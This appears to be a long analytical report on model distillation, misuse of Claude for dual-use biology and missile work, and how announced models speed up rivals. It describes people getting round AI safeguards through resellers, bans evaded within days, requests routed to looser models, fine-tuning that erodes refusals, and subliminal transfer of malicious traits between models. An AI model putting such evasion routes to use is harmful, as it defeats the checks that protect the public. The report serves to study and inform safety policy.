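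This also makes the counts of exchanges hard to interpret. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were a small fraction of the 16 million in Anthropic's February total, but 150 times as many as the s1 researchers needed. However, mathematics problems have answers that a developer can easily check, and teaching a model to carry out a long programming project may take many more examples. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in reasoning, programming and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the published work on R1 and s1 makes it plausible.

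A weaker model can be a better teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) found that student models learned more from QwQ-32B, a fairly small Qwen model, than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. A developer that protects only its newest model may therefore leave a good teacher available.

### Whether safeguards carry over

In February, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. By September, it said flatly that safeguards do not transfer. This is certainly true of Claude's classifiers, which stay on Anthropic's machines.

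Refusals are different, because Claude learned them in training and expresses them in text. A student model could learn to refuse from examples of Claude refusing. Gudibande and colleagues found a similar effect in models trained to imitate ChatGPT, which also wrote less toxic text. But a company collecting answers to improve its programming model has little reason to ask dangerous questions, so its data would contain few refusals, and it can delete those it finds.

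Harmless training data can even weaken a student model's existing refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca's data, which consists mostly of ordinary questions. The share of harmful instructions that the models obeyed rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2's chat model.

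The student's developer can still add its own safeguards. K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests, but Moonshot's choices, rather than distillation, could be the reason. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare distilled models with similar undistilled ones after giving both the same safety training.

In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distillation could also remove protections meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic's February post offers some support for this concern. It describes DeepSeek using Claude to write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was probably trying to teach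 its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude's writing to train its models in behaviour that Anthropic had not chosen.

### Dangerous ability from harmless answers

Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model could help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning, which it says improves performance on nearly every task. The report does not describe the experiments, so readers cannot tell which models Anthropic used or how large the effect was.

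The best published evidence comes from chemistry. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models on a closed model's answers to harmless questions, which its safeguards allowed. The trained models became better at hazardous chemical tasks, closing about 40% of the gap between the original open-weight model and a leading model without safeguards. They improved more when the closed model was more capable or supplied more data. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, so this evidence is not entirely independent.

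The experiment shows that blocking dangerous answers one by one is not enough to keep a dangerous skill out of a student. But its harmless questions came from subjects close to the dangerous one, so it does not establish that a student would gain as much from exchanges about, for instance, web design. Most of the exchanges in the 2026 campaigns seem to have concerned programming and general reasoning. The experiment also measured written answers, which may overstate what someone could achieve in a laboratory.

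Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a stranger way for a trait to pass between models, which they call subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the teacher was a model that gave malicious answers, its student sometimes gave them too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

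This finding does not explain how a Chinese model might acquire Claude's abilities, because it concerned preferences and tendencies, not skill at difficult tasks. The effect also largely disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models, and there is no sign that Qwen or Kimi shares one with Claude. The finding matters more when a company distils its own models, because removing every objectionable answer may not keep a fault out of the student. If the fault does pass to the student, restoring an earlier version of the teacher would not remove it from any student already trained.

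How much risk distillation adds also depends on what a rival could have done without it. If Moonshot or Alibaba would have reached the same ability alone six months later, distillation brings the danger forward by six months at most. That still leaves defenders less time to prepare, but it is a smaller effect than creating a danger that would otherwise never have existed.

### Kimi K3's weak cyber score

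Distillation might also explain why K3 did much better on general tests than at exploiting software flaws. The White House had accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's outputs. The Decoder suggested that, if so, K3 would have seen plenty of ordinary programming but very little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block it.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but nobody has tested it. Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on training K3 to find and exploit flaws. K3 was also behind the best closed models in general, and on a test of very difficult tasks, a moderate difference in ability can produce a large difference in score.

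This is also in some tension with Anthropic's claim, because K3 should have acquired more dangerous ability if such ability readily came with general reasoning. But the two ideas can both be partly right. In the chemistry experiment, the students recovered 40% of the gap from harmless answers and did not recover the other 60%.

The details of the accusation are also uncertain. Anthropic says only one of the distillation cases in its September report involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, and it attributes the attempt on Fable to Zhipu. The customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. Fable 5 had been public for only about 18 days in total when K3 launched on 16 July. Moonshot could have obtained Fable's answers elsewhere, since people were sharing them on Hugging Face in June, but it had little time to use them and must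 have done most of K3's training earlier.

A direct test would be to train the same base model twice on Claude's answers, once with the answers about computer security and once without them, and compare the results. GLM-5.3 may offer a rougher test. Anthropic says that before releasing it, Zhipu collected solutions to hacking challenges from another US company's best model. If The Decoder is right, GLM-5.3 should have improved more at exploiting software flaws than at other tasks. That would be suggestive at most, because Zhipu will have changed other parts of its training too.

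### What a developer has to decide before release

A developer can change what customers see at any time, but the change protects only later answers. Google's Gemini models displayed their full reasoning when researchers collected 1,000 examples of it for s1. Google later replaced the full reasoning with summaries, but the examples remained online. Developers therefore have to decide how much reasoning to reveal before anyone can save it.

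Timing matters more because collection can be fast. If each exchange provided one useful example, a campaign running at Alibaba's peak rate could gather as many examples as DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1 in about six and a half hours, and the 59,000 that s1 started with in under half an hour. A protection that made each answer only a hundredth as useful would stretch the six and a half hours to about 27 days. That could give a developer time to notice, but Alibaba's campaign had been running for 45 days by the end of the period covered in Anthropic's June letter. Developers therefore need both to protect their outputs and to detect campaigns.

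Claude now summarizes its reasoning, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. Withholding the full reasoning also hurts honest users. Google's change to Gemini left business customers unable to see why their applications had gone wrong, as VentureBeat (2025) reported in *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers 'debugging blind'*. Scientists also lose the material they need to check whether a model's reasoning supports its answer, or to repeat a study like s1.

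With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new programming accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation in which Claude has reasoned. This may inconvenience developers whose software shortens or corrects long conversations. Classifiers that look for distillation can also mistake ordinary use for a campaign. Anthropic points out that a single request in a campaign can look harmless and that only the repetition reveals it, but a company that uses Claude to sort thousands of customer complaints also sends the same kind of request repeatedly.

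A developer can also alter the answers. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) adjusted a teacher model's choice of words to make its reasoning worse training material. Student models trained on the altered text did much worse than those trained on ordinary text from an equally accurate teacher. But stronger protection made the teacher less accurate, so a developer would be knowingly selling honest customers a slightly worse product. The researchers tested relatively small models, and it is unclear how well the method would work against a large company that uses the data in its own way.

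Limiting access has worked best so far. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected organizations. This may be partly because attackers had easier targets, but a small group of known customers is also simpler to monitor than the general public. The restriction also excludes many people who would use the model to defend their own systems.

Identity checks are a compromise between a closed group and open access. Anthropic can now require proof of identity from users who appear to be reselling Claude or connecting from unsupported countries, and it bans those who fail. Reliable checks might have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running for Americans in June, but they would also exclude some honest people who lack suitable documents or have good reasons not to hand them over.

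How worthwhile restrictions against distillation are depends on the model. If the model's marginal risk is small, distillation threatens the developer's income far more than public safety, and safety is a weak reason to hide the model's reasoning from honest users. The safety argument is much stronger for a model with a new and dangerous ability, particularly if those likely to imitate it publish their weights. Developers benefit commercially from the restrictions in both cases, so outsiders have reason to ask whether a restriction serves safety or income.

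A developer also has to consider the models it already sells. Fable's stronger cyber safeguards made Zhipu's attempts to collect hacking skills less effective, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. According to Anthropic, Zhipu employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model, specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker. Anthropic could extend the stricter safeguards to Opus 4.6 or retire it, though either would cause some problems for customers who depend on it, but had no control over the other company's model.

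## Biological and weapons research done with Claude before the accounts were banned

Besides the distillation campaigns, Anthropic's September 2026 report described scientists who had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, and other users who had worked on missiles and drones with it. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but many of the users already had plans, documents or software that they could keep using without Claude.

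The five biology cases all involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Much biological research is dual-use: the same findings can help people develop a vaccine or a weapon, so it is often hard to tell from a request what the person intends. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

### A platform that came back within days

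In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. It can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous, and the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked every exchange about the application, so Claude gave the applicants no help with it.

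The blocked request prompted Anthropic to investigate. It found a platform that supplied Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Before the end of May, Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks the platform relied on, and told government authorities and other AI companies what it had found.

The operator regained access within days. The platform's customers kept using Claude, the chikungunya research advanced, and Claude gave editorial help with the results. The operator also arranged to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts as it detects them.

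The bans interrupted access to Claude but apparently had little effect on the research. Virologists with training and a laboratory can continue without Claude, and Anthropic has no power over their training or laboratories.

### Weeks of help from weaker models

Anthropic also discovered in May that a researcher outside the United States had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The viruses discussed have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently between people. This research could help scientists recognize a dangerous strain early. It could also cause a laboratory accident or help someone create such a strain.

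Claude helped the researcher plan studies, analyse data, interpret experiments and edit text. Anthropic describes the help as primarily clerical and the uplift as limited. "Clerical" seems to understate help with planning studies, but the researcher was using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic says cannot do expert-level biology. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models.

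When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher continued the project with Haiku 4.5. Banning the account ended Claude's help, at least under that name, but the researcher kept weeks of analysis and a very early research plan. The researcher also probably belonged to a group with its own virus samples.

### A grant application in an hour

Claude can also finish helping before anyone has time to notice. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The proposed research was on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not intervene because the applicant's stated aim was to understand how to weaken the viruses, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen them.

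Anthropic does not date this case, but its report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic would have had to find one conversation among these within the hour to interrupt the application. By the time it banned the account, the applicant already had a finished document.

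Two other researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins, which can be made into medicines or poisons. One built a catalogue of venom components and a program for designing new ones, which they said was for developing painkillers and other drugs. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxins these were. Anthropic banned these accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from countries it does not serve, but the catalogue and the design program are presumably still usable.

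### The missile engineers in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen tested a weapon. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of over 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic one. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, each with a role such as writing or reviewing code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

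The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the engineers asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever put a working weapon into service. It banned the accounts, in a month it does not specify, and shared information about the threat with governments and companies. Before the ban, the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline and needs neither Claude nor commercial engineering software.

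The ban cut the group off from Claude, which it had turned to after the failed launch. This may have been a serious loss unless the group found another model, because it had been using Claude instead of engineers. But it can keep testing designs with the toolkit as long as it has a computer to run it on.

### What outsiders can check

In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, because without names, institutions or transcripts, the public cannot check what the scientists asked or what Claude told them. Anthropic says it withheld the names because publishing them could expose people to harm when it has not established that they did anything wrong. The authorities and companies that received its findings may be able to check some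 of them.

Anthropic also benefits from appearing powerful and responsible, and Combs mentions accusations that AI companies create panic to show how capable their models are. But some of what Anthropic disclosed is embarrassing, and a company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably have left out the platform that returned within days.

Specialists disagree about how worrying the research was. Wain-Hobson collects their reactions in *Anthropic Park 2*, a critical essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was impossible to tell whether the work was connected to a state weapons programme. The biologist Kristian Andersen called it "just basic research". Wain-Hobson replies that conscientious researchers would not hide their identities.

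Concealment is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries concerned. A scientist there would have had to hide where a request came from even to get help with a harmless experiment. The deliberately vague progress reports are harder to explain this way, though government programmes can have ordinary reasons for secrecy.

It is also uncertain how much Claude added. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, told reporters that, without AI, scientists could have achieved every example he had seen, but he thought AI put such work within reach of more people. If he is right about these cases, their marginal harm is small, because the scientists would have written the same applications more slowly.

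Anthropic says the cases show that state-linked researchers routinely get around its access controls, often knowing that their work is dual-use, but it does not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the underlying problem an "information hazard", which he defined as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several types, including data hazards, which come from specific details such as a weapon's blueprint, and idea hazards, where the general idea is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which facts are important,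 even if those facts are already known.

A language model can create a hazard even when every fact in its answer is already published. A person without training might not know which papers to read or which of their claims to trust, so selecting and explaining the facts is part of the uplift.

Someone who understands an answer can remember it, write it down or teach it to others without the model. A developer can correct the model to refuse later requests, but cannot make people forget what it has already told them. A software company can repair a flaw that an attacker has learned about, but no one can correct the underlying biology.

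A ban is most useful when a project still needs help. Suppose each dangerous request has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, the chances are independent, and a banned user cannot return. The probability of getting n answers without being banned is

P = 0.95^n

P is 95% for one answer and about 8% for 50. Monitoring therefore offers little protection if a single answer is enough, but it could stop most people whose projects depend on continual advice. The real protection is weaker than this because banned users can return, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did within days, and they keep the answers they received before the ban.

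How much a ban achieves therefore depends partly on whether information or practical skill is what prevents people from making biological weapons.

### Laboratory skill as the bottleneck

Many biologists think skill is the greater obstacle. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed and fix the next one. This skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. On this view, a novice can usually do little with a dangerous answer.

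In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no laboratory instructions, and had to choose their own materials. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what people could do with AI help that classifiers did not block.

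| Outcome | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result was that the share of people who completed the three core tasks was 0.79 times as high with AI access as without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is consistent with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

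Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with access to them completed the cell culture task about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI access made success on a typical one 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate is more sensitive than the main result but deserves less weight because the researchers planned the analysis only after seeing the data.

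The models' mistakes were part of the problem. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. METR (2026), which had a researcher working on the trial, reported that the result surprised many experts.

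This is good evidence that impressive test scores do not translate directly into laboratory success. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because newer models may make fewer mistakes and people may have learned to use them better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed forecasters expected that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. Hong and colleagues' intervals make uplift that large unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

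Novices gain much more from AI when they work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. On a difficult test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, according to the Hindustan Times. That was above the 22% average for specialists but far below the 55% to 61% that recent models scored on their own. The novices evidently did not make full use of the models' abilities, a limitation that better products could reduce.

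Trained users may benefit more because they can ask precise questions and recognize a wrong answer, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also points out. The scientists in Anthropic's cases already had the practical skill that Hong and colleagues' participants lacked, so a lack of skill is unlikely to have held them back, although they also needed less help.

### The ASL-3 decision

Anthropic had to decide how to protect Claude Opus 4 before any of these 2026 results existed. When it released the model in May 2025, it activated stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), including classifiers that block a narrow range of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

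Anthropic acted without having established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

The evidence at the time was mixed. Within a year, Claude had gone from below the expert score to comfortably above it on the virology troubleshooting test. Anthropic also gave people up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Biodefence experts scored the plans of people who used Opus 4 without safeguards much higher than those of people who had only the internet, and the Opus 4 group's plans had substantially fewer critical failures. However, the trial tested only written plans, and Anthropic called such trials imperfect proxies.

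Anthropic's only laboratory trial, in 2024, had eight participants and found no uplift. Both groups did surprisingly well on basic procedures, so Anthropic inferred that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought. That inference looks weaker now that only nine of the 153 participants in Hong and colleagues' study have completed a harder set of tasks.

The case for ASL-3 is that unnecessary safeguards are easier to correct than missing ones. If Opus 4 was harmless, the classifiers cost money and inconvenienced some honest users, but Anthropic could relax them later. Without classifiers, Anthropic might have learned that the model was dangerous only after somebody had obtained dangerous help from it. Hong and colleagues' results don't make the decision a mistake, because Anthropic could not have known them at the time and even a small chance of helping to cause a pandemic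 can outweigh a modest inconvenience.

This reasoning needs a limit, because a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely, could seem to justify almost any restriction. To reduce the downsides, Anthropic blocked only a narrow class of information and applied the classifiers only to models whose danger it could not rule out. In September 2025, the classifiers still covered only the Opus 4 family.

Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, so it mainly tried to keep novices away from known weapons. In 2026, it accepted more interference with legitimate research because it could no longer rule out such help from its newest models. Fable 5 restricts a wide range of dual-use research questions, including many that honest biologists ask.

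### What the classifiers stopped and what they let through

Anthropic's classifiers had an advantage over any ban because they were in place before the users in the September report made their requests, and so could stop Claude from giving answers that could not be recovered later. They prevented Claude from helping with the chikungunya application at all and kept the bird flu researcher on weaker models. The blocked application also alerted Anthropic to the platform.

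But a classifier protects only the models it covers. The bird flu researcher could still use Anthropic's older and weaker models, and the platform could send its customers' requests to other companies. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked these users voluntarily and that no legal guardrails against such use exist. A competitor can use looser classifiers, and someone with an open-weight model can run it without any.

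Anthropic's classifiers largely did not impede the toxin research, and the company says this was by design. They were meant to stop novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. The toxin researchers were experts designing new compounds that might become drugs or poisons. Blocking all such work would have prevented useful medical research, and it is rarely clear from a request whether a scientist intends to make a drug or a poison.

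More accurate classifiers would not solve this problem, because an honest researcher and a malicious one can send identical requests. Telling them apart requires information about the person asking.

### Vetted access

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted-user programmes. A developer would check users and their institutions before giving them access, and keep enough data to detect misuse. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, similarly suggests that developers might offer AI agents that use biological tools to trusted users with safe and defensive purposes before offering them more widely.

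Vetting can let most honest researchers get an answer while stopping most misuse. Suppose 10,000 researchers ask the same dual-use question and 10 of them would misuse the answer. A classifier that blocks the question stops all 10 but also turns away the 9,990 honest researchers. If vetting instead rejects nine of the 10 and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest researchers, about 9,490 of the honest ones get the answer, roughly 500 do not, and one person misuses it.

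That one person keeps the answer permanently. Vetting reduces how many people can cause residual harm, but it does not make that harm easier to reverse. Vetting is reasonable for a question whose worst consequences are limited, but much harder to defend if a single misuse could start a pandemic. A developer could combine the two methods by blocking the most dangerous information for almost everyone and offering the rest to approved users.

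Anthropic's cases also show why vetting is difficult. The scientists worked in credible institutions, and at least two contributed to state-supported research programmes, so their employers could presumably have vouched for them. Checking credentials would keep out novices and impostors, but not real virologists working for a government that wanted to misuse their research. Anthropic mentions that many scientists in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme did not know its purpose, so even an honest applicant may not know how others will use the results.

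Somebody also has to decide who qualifies. One researcher whom Wain-Hobson quotes worried that a company like Anthropic could decide whether a type of research was dangerous and "just shut it down". Wain-Hobson trusts academics even less than companies to make this decision, because he thinks academics have defended reckless experiments in the past. But companies have commercial interests, and their choices can exclude capable scientists because of where they live. If those scientists switch to a model that nobody monitors, Anthropic can no longer see what they are doing, and it considers that information valuable to governments.

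On 24 October 2026 the UK announced a non-profit research organization that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, with up to £300 million from the government and companies (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic will give it trusted access to their models, and Google DeepMind will look to do the same, according to a reprint of the announcement (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Great Britain*). Such an organization is one of the easier applicants to approve for such access because its purpose is public and a government helps to fund it. A small university laboratory studying the same viruses would look like a weaker applicant, even if its work were just as useful.

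## GPT-3, o1 and Claude Mythos Preview: demonstrations that others followed

A developer can help its rivals just by announcing a model, even one it never releases, because the announcement shows them that the model's abilities are possible.

Before anyone has shown that an idea works, a developer must pay for an experiment that may fail. Suppose a project costs $50 million and would be worth $200 million if it succeeded. A company that gives it a 10% chance expects to get back only $20 million, so it spends the money on something else. If a competitor then succeeds, the company might raise its estimate to 60%, which brings the expected return to $120 million and justifies moving staff and processors to the project. The competitor's announcement may also contain clues about the method, which save the company from trying approaches that don't work.

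### GPT-3 and the discovery that scale worked

In May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Customers could use the model over the internet, but OpenAI kept the weights private. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study, Ben Cottier investigated what other developers did next. He based the study on nine models and on conversations or emails with about 30 experts.

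DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, but waited another year to publish it. Meta was the first to deliberately replicate GPT-3, releasing OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. OPT-175B scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. EleutherAI had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded when Cottier wrote.

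Computing costs held developers back most, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right expertise. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts, and that Meta spent about $6 million on OPT-175B. By the time Meta trained its model, processors were more efficient, and other developers had published useful methods and free software.

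DeepMind and Google already had the processors, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they did not know how useful it would be or how predictably language models improved as they got bigger. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most helped developers catch up, ahead of donated computing and free software. The GPT-3 paper attracted less excitement than the examples of the model's work that people later posted on Twitter.

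In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the study, Cottier guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving told him that DeepMind started building larger language models soon after Irving moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". GPT-3 therefore seems to have sped up work that DeepMind had already begun.

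If the six-month estimate is right, DeepMind would have finished Gopher around June 2021 without GPT-3, instead of December 2020. The seven-month gap between GPT-3 and Gopher is not enough to show this, because the gap would have been the same if DeepMind had been on course to finish in December anyway and GPT-3 had no effect.

Cottier also estimates that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected, which supports the idea that it surprised OpenAI's rivals. But he averaged three very different estimates, of about 2, 12 and 25 months, and the 12-month estimate came from a researcher's offhand comment. He warns that many of his figures are highly uncertain.

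Withholding technical details seems to slow small teams more than large ones. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by only two weeks. EleutherAI saved about a month by copying the training settings in OpenAI's paper.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. It also reported that o1 kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, while GPT-4o scored 12%.

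OpenAI did not publish o1's training recipe. It showed the model's full reasoning for a few sample problems but otherwise gave users only a summary. Its stated reasons included "competitive advantage", user experience and its wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. Competitors still knew that reinforcement learning had produced a much better model.

DeepSeek released R1 four months later, with its weights and a detailed account of its training, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it worked examples. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded those with the correct result and the required format, whatever reasoning had led to them. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the others in its group:

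A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, the others receive 0, and all have the right format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for a correct answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves some of the problems.

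R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, behaviors that DeepSeek says it did not explicitly teach the model. In one solution, an intermediate version wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and went back over the problem. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek trained it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then put it through several more rounds of training.

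If this account is accurate, DeepSeek worked out for itself how to achieve results similar to o1's, with some indirect help from answers by OpenAI's models in its training data. OpenAI's announcement could also have helped by identifying reinforcement learning as a promising approach and making it easier to persist after early failures. But DeepSeek may have started before September, and we can't tell from the four-month interval whether it did.

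DeepSeek disclosed much more than OpenAI had, including the algorithm, the reward rules and many of the training settings. OpenAI could keep its own training method private but could not stop another developer from finding one that worked and publishing it.

### Mythos Preview's restricted release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations responsible for critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

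The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that it later used to test Kimi K3. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, as in the K3 test.

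In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for two more models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

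Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws it has been told about. Epoch AI estimated that the version of Mythos Preview available to Anthropic's partners was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: three to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). An earlier version of Mythos Preview had been close to GPT-5.5, which explains some of the disagreement about how exceptional the model was.

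Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic paid for an unusually large search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

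### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

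The table shows totals for flaws of every severity that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
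| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

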